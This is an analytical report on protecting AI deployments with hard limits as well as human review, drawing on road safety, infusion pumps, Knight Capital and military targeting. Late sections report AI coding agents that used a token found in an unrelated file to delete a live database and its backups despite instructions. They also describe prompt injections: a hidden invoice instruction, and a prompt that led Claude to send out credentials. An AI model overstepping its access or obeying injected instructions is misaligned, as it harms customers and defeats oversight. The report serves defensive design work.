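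Better software clearly can prevent a great deal of harm, which complicates the argument for limits. Most of the fall in injury crashes with Waymo's taxis seems to come from the cars crashing less often, and a smaller part from their crashes being milder. This sits uneasily with Leveson's first lesson, as Dobbe describes it, that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. But a deployer who buys an AI system usually can't make it much more reliable, and may not know how reliable it is. It can decide what the system's account is able to do.

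### Lessons that carry over

The most basic lesson from roads, to plan for lapses, applies well to AI. Leveson treats operator error as a product of the environment, so reducing it means changing the environment. Dobbe warns that oversight rules can turn into "rubber stamping", with frontline staff blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

Another lesson that applies to AI is to keep the safeguard separate from the thing that may fail. A crash barrier doesn't depend on the driver's skill. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, recommend a similar arrangement for AI, based on their experience with critical systems such as aircraft controls. The designer defines a region in which the system is safe, and a simple external program, called a guard, keeps the system within it. They compare relying on adjustments to the AI model itself to "the fox guarding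 the henhouse". The guard doesn't need a model of how the AI works, just as operators of a nuclear reactor can monitor its core through a few measurements of temperature, pressure, flow and nuclear activity without modelling everything inside it.

Limits on where and when people use a system need enforcing too. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that safety standards often assume a human operator will keep a machine within its intended conditions, as a pilot does by avoiding extreme weather. Without an attentive operator, the machine has to keep itself within those conditions. A driving system designed for motorways should refuse to start on a road with cross-traffic, and a tool that a hospital has tested only on adults should refuse to process a child's record.

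The Safe System doesn't let planners offset one death against lives saved elsewhere. Koopman and Widen similarly define safety for automated vehicles as meeting a set of constraints, not simply as lowering total risk. In one of their hypotheticals, automation halves all road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed, which many people would rightly refuse to call safe. A real dispute of this kind arose in Austin, where Waymo's taxis illegally passed stopped school buses. None of the incidents involved a collision, and according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), the company was confident that its cars were safer than human drivers around school buses, but even if they are, they still have to stop.

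Finally, safeguards tend to weaken under pressure to save money, and Leveson advises watching for early signs of this. Road authorities can do so by tracking average speeds before anyone dies, and AI deployers by tracking how often staff raise a spending cap or grant an agent extra permissions.

These scholars' agreement with the Safe System is encouraging, but they argue from past accidents and engineering practice. They do not report a trial in which an AI deployment with hard limits caused less harm than one without.

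### Lessons that need changing

Road planners can mostly treat crashes as separate events, because one driver glancing at a phone doesn't make other drivers do the same. AI errors are less independent. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the US road-safety agency, argues in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that self-driving cars move human error from the driver to the people who write the software. A mistake in that software can affect every car that runs it. Waymo had to recall the software in 3,067 vehicles to fix the school-bus problem, according to the NTSB.

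When every copy of a system shares a fault, the company has the advantage of being able to correct them all at once. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo did this on 17 November 2025 and believed that its cars now handled school buses better than people do. But the NTSB is also investigating incidents from January 2026, so a quick update does not always fix the fault completely.

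The simple sum for comparing designs doesn't work when an error is repeated, because a single catch rate no longer describes how reviewers will perform. If ten reviewers each have an even chance of spotting a repeated error, and their chances are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is only about 1 in 1,000. But if the error looks correct to anyone with their training, all ten will probably miss it, and adding more reviewers with the same training is unlikely to help. An automatic check may also help less than expected, since Bloomfield and Rushby warn that designers can't assume a system and its backup will fail independently. The designer therefore needs to limit what all copies together can do in a given period, as well as what each action can do.

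When one cause affects many vehicles at once, it can also overwhelm the people who support them. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's taxis crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights, and many of them requested confirmation at about the same time. Waymo acknowledges in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that the backlog delayed some responses and added to the congestion. Cummings and Koopman want operators to obtain additional permits once their fleets are large enough for large-scale failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). An organisation with enough people to review its AI systems on an average day may likewise have far too few when many of those systems need help at once.

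The road approach also has to change to account for attackers. Road users rarely attack the road, so a planner can assume that an improbable combination of mistakes will seldom occur. Someone who wants to misuse an AI system can search for its rare failures and trigger them deliberately. For example, they could hide an instruction to change a supplier's bank details inside an invoice that the system reads. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a British government slogan, "if it's not secure it's not safe". The designer should assume that somebody will eventually make the system issue the most harmful command its account allows, and should set the limits accordingly. The limits also need protection from tampering by outsiders and by the AI system itself.

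Stopping an AI system can cause harm, even though slowing down is usually the safe choice on a road. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which driverless taxis interfered with its work, some of them because a car had stopped when its software couldn't handle the situation. Koopman and Widen note that nobody definitively showed that these incidents injured anyone, but they could have delayed help. In another case, a driverless taxi hit a pedestrian and stopped, then lost track of the person and pulled over, dragging the pedestrian underneath. Software that blocks a suspicious benefit payment may leave someone unable to buy food. Before choosing a limit, the designer has to work out what happens to people while it is in force.

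### Lessons that fail

Speed limits under the Safe System are based on measurements of what the human body can tolerate, such as the 30 km/h limit for streets with pedestrians. AI has no equivalent set of limits. The harm from a wrong refusal or bad advice depends on a person's savings, health, family and other options. One household can wait two months for a payment that another needs for this week's rent. Bodies vary too, but researchers can measure how much age adds to the risk.

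In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, authorities that used a system to classify claimants by risk wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many fell deep into debt, and some had to sell their homes. Dobbe argues that the designers should have considered what a false accusation would do to a family's finances and health. When there is no established threshold, a designer has to start with the people who have most to lose, and somebody accountable has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Bloomfield and Rushby treat that decision as social and political, and the answer can differ sharply between technologies. They mention a judgement that the risk of being killed by an automated vehicle is 100 times less tolerable than the same risk from a human driver.

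The size of the effects measured on roads doesn't carry over to AI either. The effect of Sweden's cable barriers depends on Swedish traffic, cars and roads, so we can't use it to predict how much harm a spending cap or a holding area will prevent.

Most AI deployers also cannot rely on accident statistics as road authorities do. Roads change slowly enough for researchers to spend years counting crashes, but a supplier may replace an AI model within months. Even for cars, the evidence can come late. When the IIHS published its findings on partial automation, the vehicles it had studied were five to eleven years old.

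How long such evidence takes to gather depends on how often the harm occurs and how many cases there are. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles where its taxis operate. To show with 95% confidence that a new software version does better, its taxis would have to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash (3 ÷ 0.21). At their average pace since the end of 2024, that would take roughly five weeks. A clinic whose current AI tool seriously harms 1 patient in 10,000 would need about 30,000 patients without such harm to show with the same confidence that a new version does better, and the supplier might change the model again before then. The clinic can test a hard limit much sooner by entering an excessive dose in a test record and checking that the software refuses it.

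## Deciding which AI uses need hard limits

An organisation that uses AI for fifty tasks can't build a hard limit for each of them, and most won't need one. A clumsy sentence in a newsletter and a tenfold overdose can both start as a wrong output that a reviewer missed, but only the overdose can kill somebody. Four questions help to sort the uses:

1. Could one missed error, or one error repeated across many cases, cause serious harm?
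2. Can somebody undo the error before the harm sets in?
3. Can reviewers catch it, given their time, their information and their measured catch rate?
4. Can a machine enforce a limit without judging the individual case?

Review alone is enough when an error can't cause serious harm or somebody can reliably undo it in time, and in those cases checking a sample may do. When an error would cause serious, permanent harm, the organisation needs a hard limit unless reviewers catch nearly all the errors. Reviewers still have to deal with any serious outcomes the limit doesn't cover.

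When reviewers can't catch the errors and no machine can enforce a suitable limit, the organisation should not deploy the system in that form. Manheim and Homewood argue that control requires either limits defined in advance or a person's immediate judgement about what to allow, so a deployment with neither is not under control.

Judging whether an AI use could cause serious harm requires considering failures that affect many cases at once, but people tend to picture only one case. A pharmacy's reminder system causes little trouble if it skips one message, but if an update makes it skip every message to patients on blood thinners, some of them may have strokes.

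When the European Commission considers adding a use to the AI Act's high-risk list, it may not treat an outcome that damages health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This is a sensible default for injuries, but too strict for sorting everyday uses. A bank that wrongly freezes an account for ten minutes has interfered with somebody's property but has usually done no lasting damage. Where undoing an error depends on a hard limit, such as the hospital's holding area, the organisation has to keep that limit in place.

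A computer can enforce a limit without judgement if the rule compares values it can read directly, such as an amount, a date or a count. One example is "no payment above €5,000", and regulators already require limits of this kind on automated trading. A rule against unfair payments would require a judgement about what is unfair. If a second AI model makes that judgement, the organisation has added another reviewer that can be wrong.

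### How good would the reviewers have to be?

The catch rate that a deployment needs follows from two numbers:

required catch rate = 1 − (tolerated serious harms ÷ serious harms expected without review)

Suppose a system performs a million actions a year, gets 1 in 10,000 wrong, and 1 in 10 of those errors would cause serious harm. Without review, it would make 100 errors and cause 10 serious harms a year. If the organisation will tolerate one serious harm per decade, or 0.1 a year, its reviewers have to catch 99% of the errors (1 − 0.1 ÷ 10). Tolerating one a year would lower the requirement to 90%. If its reviewers caught 13.6% of the errors, as the testers in Anthropic's trial did, the organisation would have about 8.6 serious harms a year.

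Few organisations could show that their reviewers catch 99% of errors, since the reviewers would have to catch about 300 seeded errors without missing any. A hard limit lowers the catch rate they need. If it prevents 90% of the serious harms, leaving one a year, reviewers need to catch 90% of the errors that would cause the remaining harms. If it prevents 99%, the deployment meets its target even if reviewers catch nothing.

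The formula assumes that reviewers miss serious errors as often as harmless ones, and its result is only as accurate as the estimate of harm without review. If the system actually gets 3 actions in 10,000 wrong, the required catch rate rises from 99% to about 99.7%, so reviewers may miss only 1 error in 300 instead of 1 in 100. The required rate is also a long-run average. Even if reviewers achieve it, the chance of at least one serious harm in any given decade is about 63%, assuming the harms are independent.

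Somebody accountable should set the tolerated number of serious harms before anyone measures the catch rate, or the number will tend to drift towards whatever the reviewers achieve. Setting a number doesn't mean regarding those harms as acceptable, though a planner committed to Vision Zero may object to tolerating any. Road designers also work with a threshold, often a 10% risk of serious injury, and they don't regard the injuries that still happen as acceptable.

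### Six uses compared

The table applies the four questions to six common uses. The results depend on how an organisation sets up each use, so changing the design can move a use to a different category.

| Use | Worst result of a missed error | Limit that needs no judgement | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent with access to live systems | Permanent loss or leak of customer data | Remove the permissions to erase backups or send data out | Hard limit |
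| Drug dosing | Fatal overdose | Maximum dose for the patient's weight | Limit plus review |
| Cancer-screening support | Cancer found too late | None that prevents a missed cancer | Review alone |
| Job-applicant screening | The same people shut out of many jobs | None that detects unfairness | Review alone, if somebody checks the overall results |
| Chatbot as the only counsellor for people in crisis | Death | None that separates a harmful reply from a helpful one | Do not deploy |
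| Drafting routine letters | Confusion or annoyance | Rarely needed | Review alone |

The coding agent is the clearest case for a hard limit because reviewers catch too few dangerous commands, and a company can withdraw a permission without judging what the agent is trying to do. If the agent can both read customers' medical records and connect to outside websites, it can leak the records, and no backup will make them private again. So besides protecting the backups, the company has to remove one of those two permissions. These limits cover only what the agent does itself. People still need to review and test the code it writes, which may cause harm later when it runs in a product.

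A hard limit on drug doses stops the largest errors but misses many smaller ones. Suppose the maximum is 10 mg per kilogram, so a 20 kg child can receive at most 200 mg. If a misplaced decimal point makes the software recommend 1,500 mg instead of 150 mg, the limit blocks the dose. But if the child has weak kidneys and should receive only 50 mg, the limit allows a recommendation of 150 mg, and a pharmacist has to catch the error. The limit also depends on the recorded weight. If a nurse enters the weight in pounds, the software treats 44 pounds as 44 kg and allows up to 440 mg.

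Software that marks suspicious areas on a scan can't have a hard limit against missing cancers, because finding them is its task. A hospital can prevent the software from closing a case, so that a doctor sees every scan, but the doctor may still agree with a wrong all-clear. A limit of one missed cancer per decade wouldn't work either, since doctors without AI miss far more than that. A better standard is the number doctors missed before they used the software. If doctors alone miss 20 cancers in every 10,000 scans and the software alone would miss 30, doctors using it have to catch at least a third of the cancers it misses (1 − 20 ÷ 30) and dismiss none that it finds, or patients are better off without it.

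Software that screens job applicants can effectively reject people even if a hard limit stops it from sending rejections. If 1,000 people apply and the recruiter reads only the software's top 50 applications, the software has in effect rejected the other 950 people. One wrong rejection seldom causes serious harm, but when many employers buy the same software, it can mark the same person down every time. A recruiter reading applications one at a time won't notice a pattern of discrimination, so somebody has to compare the results for different groups. A small employer has too few applicants to do this reliably and would need the provider to pool results from many customers.

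A chatbot set up as the only source of help for people in crisis fails on every question. A bad reply could contribute to a death, and nobody checks it before the person reads it. The answer changes if the software can't contact the caller and only suggests replies to a trained helpline worker, because that combines a limit with human review. A general-purpose chatbot is a harder case because people in crisis will use it whether or not the provider intends them to. The provider can display a helpline number at all times, but it has to rely on an AI model to recognise who is in danger, and the model will miss some people. Withdrawing the chatbot would take it away from people who find it helpful. Answering the four questions identifies this risk but doesn't determine whether the benefits justify it.

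When a landlord uses AI to draft letters to tenants, routine letters need little more than a quick read. A letter that gives the deadline for appealing against eviction needs a hard limit, because a tenant given the wrong date could lose their home, and a single fault could put the wrong date in thousands of letters. The landlord's case system can insert the correct date in a field that the drafting tool cannot change.

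### Military target selection

In targeting, the intended action is lethal, so an error can kill people nobody meant to attack. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 has made this question urgent. In the first 24 hours, the US military used Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built on Palantir software, to help strike more than 1,000 targets. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, that was ten times what had been possible before Maven.

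This works out to one target every 86 seconds or less. That overall pace doesn't measure how long anyone had to check a target, because a hundred teams working in parallel could have spent more than two hours on each, and planners may have selected many targets well before the war. The campaign continued at a slower pace. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about one every four minutes.

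On the first day, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The Arms Control Association puts the death toll at more than 170.

Most of what is known about the causes comes from press reports citing officials. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post report that early findings pointed to a US strike and probably an intelligence error. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises a later Bloomberg investigation. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Satellite images showed that it had since gained separate entrances, a playground and walls dividing it from the military area. Some analysts noticed these changes, but the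 main targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, similarly describes an analyst's note that others missed and computer systems that did not exchange information.

The accounts disagree about the part AI played. Bloomberg's sources listed heavy reliance on AI among the failures, while those in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a legal analysis, argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but helped people act on it faster, with less chance to verify it. Semafor describes Maven as a single program for planning strikes that cuts hours or days of work to minutes. The Decoder reports that Maven included Anthropic's Claude model, which suggested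 roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but that doesn't show whether the school was one of them. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, and without them nobody outside the inquiry can establish the cause.

The four questions still apply to this kind of system. Nobody can undo a strike, so reviewers have to catch the error beforehand. Semafor points out that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite photos with old ones. Paying closer attention doesn't help a reviewer whose file contains the same mistake as the AI system's. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, also thinks reviewers have exceedingly little time.

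A machine could enforce some useful limits on target selection. It could refuse any target that nobody has checked against recent images, or cap the number of new targets per day at what analysts have time to verify. It could also block every school and hospital on a list, but not those missing from it. Enforcing these limits does not establish whether a building is a school today or whether attacking it would be lawful. Target selection therefore also needs review, and a military that has not measured how many wrong targets its reviewers catch has no good grounds for deploying an AI system to select targets.

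Targeting without AI also kills civilians. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed human error. AI may also help with verification. *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (The Yeshiva World, 2026) reports that US Central Command has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence since the Minab strike. These points support using AI to look for reasons not to strike, but they are a weaker defence of using it to strike faster. If a military strikes ten times as many targets a day, the share of wrong targets has to fall by nine-tenths to keep the daily number of wrong strikes from rising. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, in which case nobody can know whether that share has fallen.

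### Uses that EU law bans outright

The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. For other uses, Article 5 puts some in the "do not deploy" category by law. The European Commission lists nine prohibited practices, which in shortened form are:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting crime from a person's profile or personality alone
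- building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer characteristics such as race or religion
- live biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions
- generating intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material

The first eight bans have applied since February 2025. The Digital Omnibus added a ninth, which took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Parliament timeline.

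Banning a use of AI is different from limiting what the AI can do within that use. A hospital that caps the dose its software can recommend still wants the software to recommend doses. A government's social scoring system would do what the ban is meant to prevent even if it were perfectly accurate, so capping the size or number of its errors wouldn't help. Unlike a cap built into software, Article 5 doesn't physically prevent an employer from running emotion recognition on its staff, so the ban depends on people obeying it and on regulators finding those who don't. About a year after the first bans began to apply, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* noted that no authority had announced any enforcement action.

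Live biometric identification shows how a ban and limits can work together. Police may use it only for certain purposes, such as finding a trafficking victim, preventing an imminent attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. According to Osborne Clarke's text, a court or independent authority normally has to approve each use in advance and restrict it to the time, places and people that are strictly necessary. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. A police force could turn several of these legal conditions into hard limits by using software that searches only for the faces named in the approval, uses only the listed cameras, and shuts down after 24 hours if nobody has filed a request.

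The new ban on intimate images and child abuse material is absolute for a system whose purpose is to make them. For a general image generator, the ban applies to the provider only if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards that reliably prevent it. The provider must account for foreseeable misuse, including attempts to get round the safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the prohibited purpose, and the European Parliament and Council say explicitly that accidental generation does not count. The ban therefore relies mainly on the system's design to prevent harm, much as the Safe System approach does with roads.

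However, the safeguards mentioned in the regulation include training a model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. These can fail when a model misjudges a request. Safeguards satisfy the regulation if they match the state of the art and sufficiently reduce the likelihood of such material, so an image generator can comply with the ban without a hard limit.

### When a hard limit is the wrong answer

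A rule written in advance will sometimes block the right action. Suppose a flood cuts the power to a hospital, and its AI purchasing agent needs to order generators that cost more than the daily cap. The cap does no harm if a manager can raise it in ten minutes and the hospital's batteries last for hours, but patients could die if the batteries last only five minutes. A limit is the wrong choice when keeping to it could cause serious harm before an authorised person can lift it. Frequent exceptions are also a bad sign, because staff who have to lift a limit every day will soon do so without thinking.

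Santoro replies in *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don’t?* that designers can build many exceptions into the system. If emergency workers can say which patterns of driving and timing make a white van suspicious, a model can use those patterns too. But this works only for exceptions people already know about, such as a patient group that needs a higher dose. Even a more sophisticated model still needs a limit on what it can do when it is wrong.

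Limits can also cause serious harm by blocking uses that would prevent it, so a hospital should count harms on both sides. Suppose its dose limit prevents 4 serious overdoses a year but delays 200 high doses that patients need. If 1 in 1,000 of those delays causes serious harm, the limit causes 0.2 serious harms a year on average and is clearly worth having. If 1 in 20 does, the limit causes 10, and the hospital should change or remove it. Inconvenience alone is a much weaker objection. Waiting an hour for permission to delete a database is a minor problem for a developer compared with losing the data.

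For discrimination, there may be no threshold to enforce. Santoro describes software that sends police disproportionately to minority neighbourhoods. Each dispatch may look reasonable, and the unfairness appears only across many of them. Blocking individual dispatches would not correct the pattern and could leave someone without help. Santoro argues for correcting the training data, changing how the model measures risk and deciding openly how to weigh fairness against speed. This seems right, although his article offers no evidence of how well such remedies work.

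A machine could enforce a numerical rule, such as the 80% fairness threshold in Laux and Ruschemeier's example, but somebody has to choose the measure, and software can meet the threshold while rejecting women who should have been selected. A hard limit therefore can't be the main protection against discrimination. Narrower limits can still be useful, such as preventing recruitment software from reading an applicant's age, though the software may infer age from the year of a degree. The employer has to check the results for each age group. If neither the employer nor the provider can do that, the employer should not let the software choose which applications people read.

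## Building limits that hold when people do not pay attention

A hard limit has to be somewhere the AI model can't change it, such as in the database, the payment system or the operating system. The table lists seven kinds, roughly from strongest to weakest, by how much still has to go right after an agent makes a mistake. For example, nothing else has to go right if an agent can't delete a file, but if the storage system only delays the deletion, somebody has to notice it in time.

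| Limit | What enforces it | What it costs | How its failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the ability | The permissions of the agent's account | Staff have to do that part of the work | The log contains an action the agent should not have been able to take |
| Cap the size of an action | The database or payment system, which refuses anything larger | Staff have to handle large but legitimate jobs | Many actions just below the cap add up to a large one |
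| Cap the rate and reach | A counter shared by all copies of the agent | Work queues up at busy times | The combined total passes the cap although no single copy has |
| Delay the action and keep it reversible | The system that stores the data or sends the money | Extra storage and slower service | Somebody finds the error after the delay has ended |
| Isolate the environment | The operating system or a virtual machine | Setup work, and a poorer view for security staff | Data or commands turn up outside |
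| Require a precondition | A separate program that checks a fact first | Waiting when the fact is missing or out of date | The condition holds only on paper, as with a backup that won't restore |
| Stop automatically on a signal | A separate program that watches a measurement and cuts the agent off | False alarms interrupt good work | The stop comes late or not at all |

The order isn't strict. A sealed environment with nothing valuable inside protects as well as withholding a permission does, and a one-hour delay may protect less than a good automatic stop. The automatic stop comes last because it usually can't trigger until some damage has happened. For example, a program that suspends an agent once it has deleted 500 files in a minute can't prevent those 500 deletions.

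### An agent that deleted a live database

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live production database that the company's customers depend on.

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, gives the fullest account. Crane writes that the agent was doing a routine task in a test copy of the system when some login details didn't match. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. For this it needed a token, which works like a password for programs, and it found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage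 web addresses, but Railway also accepted it for deleting volumes. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups that Railway kept with the volume.

The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Afterwards it generated a list of the rules it had broken and a statement that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy. A language model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of why it acted, although headlines called this one a confession. The incident is much better evidence that instructions in a prompt don't limit what an agent can do.

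On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars and the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, because the newest backup he could restore was three months old. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. However, Abdelwahab's article for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reports that the company later recovered all the data.

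Three changes would each have led to a different weekend.

If the token had worked only in the test environment, Railway would have refused the command and PocketOS would have lost nothing. Crane complains that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already restrict a token to one project or environment, but admits that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. The restrictions he describes seem to limit where a token works, not which commands it allows. If so, a token for managing the live system's web addresses could still have been used to delete the live database, and PocketOS needed one that could only change addresses. It also needed to store the token where the agent couldn't get it, since restricting the agent's own account does little good if the agent can find and use someone else's token.

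With a nightly copy under another account, Crane could have restored the database on Friday evening and lost less than a day of bookings, although the outage would still have happened. Railway did keep emergency copies elsewhere, but Crane could not restore those himself, and after 30 hours he still didn't know whether Railway could. The owner of DataTalks.Club, a site for online courses, had a similar experience when a Claude Code agent deleted the site's database. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reports that he changed nothing about the agent and instead added more backups in more places, daily tests that they restore, and protection against deletion.

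Delayed deletion would have helped almost as much as the restricted token. Crane publicly alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have left plenty of time to undo the command. But 48 hours could pass over a weekend without anyone checking, so the delay needs to be longer than the longest period in which nobody would look.

Delayed deletion doesn't help if the agent fills the database with wrong values instead of deleting it, but old backups do. Deployments of newer models still need such protection. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data.

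### Warnings and hard stops on infusion pumps

Hospitals have for years used machines that have both soft and hard limits. A smart infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's vein, compares the dose a nurse enters with the range the hospital has set for that drug. The nurse can confirm a dose beyond a soft limit, but must change the settings or cancel if the dose is beyond a hard limit.

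*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) covers 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions from 2014 to 2020. Staff overrode 92.9% of soft-limit warnings and 97.8% of warnings about a sudden change in rate. Hard limits produced about 7% of the alerts but 68% of the cases in which staff changed the settings.

The contrast is partly true by definition, because staff cannot override a hard limit. The data also don't show how many of the blocked doses would have hurt anyone, and many of the overridden warnings probably concerned doses that were right for the patient. All the researchers work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps.

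Melton, Timmons and colleagues (2019), in *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, studied infusion pumps in one Cincinnati intensive care unit for newborns. Nurses overrode 79% of warnings about high doses, but hard limits stopped 160 attempts to exceed the maximum dose, some at 7 to 29 times that dose. The researchers checked 20 of these and judged 15 to be real discrepancies. In the other five, nurses may just have been running the pump fast to fill its tubing. The hard limits stopped about one attempt for every 2,300 infusions started, and people checking by eye tend to miss errors that rare.

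The pump misses many other errors, such as a nurse selecting the wrong drug or patient, if the dose is normal for the drug on the screen. In a test at a Helsinki hospital, Kuitunen, Kärkkäinen and colleagues programmed pumps with deliberate errors (*Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, 2022). The limits triggered a warning for every tenfold overdose, but for only 24% of cases in which the researchers swapped the rates of two drugs. *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)*, a study protocol, cites an earlier hospital-wide survey that found 37 wrong rates and 14 wrong drugs. The surveyors estimated that smart pumps without links to other hospital systems would have prevented only one of these errors.

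A 2013 review described by AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research, found only limited evidence that smart pumps prevent medical errors. A spending cap on an AI agent will probably have a similar record, since it can't stop a small payment to the wrong supplier.

### Knight Capital and the market access rule

Finance has gone further than medicine by making some hard limits a legal duty. The American broker Knight Capital best shows why. It lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012.

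According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician forgot to copy new trading software to one of eight servers. When the market opened, customer orders activated old code on that server. The old code could no longer detect when an order was complete, so it kept sending orders. Knight made over 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 small customer orders.

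Staff had several chances to stop this. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the software that sent the orders, and the monitoring screen didn't display it. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which made the problem worse.

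Knight built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions over 45 minutes, an average of roughly $2.5 million a second. At that rate, a $2 million limit that blocked orders automatically would have taken effect within about a second. It would have worked even if nobody knew about the forgotten server. Automatic limits have the same advantage with AI models, whose mistakes are hard to predict.

Such a limit was already a legal requirement. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) had introduced what people call the market access rule. Brokers with direct access to an exchange must have controls reasonably designed to block two kinds of order before they reach the market:

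- orders that would take a customer or the firm past a credit or capital threshold set in advance
- orders that are clearly wrong in price or size, or that look like duplicates

The firm also has to review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive has to certify that they comply.

Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied, but the review mostly confirmed that existing controls worked and didn't cover what would happen if the order software malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* describes as the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that supervises American brokers, describes periodic testing of the controls as the basis for the chief executive's certification.

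It is unclear how many trading disasters the rule has prevented, partly because a blocked order causes no loss for anyone to report. The rule is still a useful precedent because it shows that a regulator can require automatic limits without setting the numbers for each firm. Knight's case, however, shows that a firm can sign off on such a requirement without having built the limit.

### How Anthropic contains its agents

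Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) divides an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the potential damage grows as agents gain skills and access. Anthropic therefore limits the agent's environment first, and uses training, prompts and filters to steer the model within it.

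The strength of the isolation depends on what the user can judge. Developers using Claude Code can usually read the commands it wants to run, so Claude Code works on their own computers with an optional sandbox, where the operating system lets commands write only to certain folders and blocks open network access. Office workers using Claude Cowork mostly can't read such commands, so Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can access little more than the folder the user has chosen. Passwords stay outside the virtual machine, and one setting lets Claude change files but not delete them.

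The sandbox cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. Hard limits like this also help reviewers, who have more attention for the remaining requests when they see fewer harmless ones.

Anthropic also describes an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a harmful prompt. The prompt's ordinary steps hid an instruction to send login credentials to an outside address, and Claude followed it in 24 of 25 attempts. Filters had nothing unusual to detect because the instruction came from the user. A limit on network connections or on which files Claude could read would have worked regardless of what the prompt contained.

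Isolation can also cause problems. Cowork's agent originally ran entirely inside the virtual machine, so a failure at start-up made the product unusable. Anthropic moved the agent out, so that only the code it executes still runs in the virtual machine. Companies also found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets them export logs afterwards, but accepts that this is not the same as live monitoring.

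One failure came through the connection to Anthropic's servers, which Cowork cannot run without. A malicious file could use that connection to send a user's documents to a stranger's account. Anthropic concluded that allowing a destination means allowing everything a program can do there. In the incidents it describes, the widely used isolation tools worked and the parts Anthropic had built itself failed, so a deployer should prefer tools that many others have tested. Anthropic chose which failures to publish, but a company has little reason to invent failures that make its own engineering look weak.

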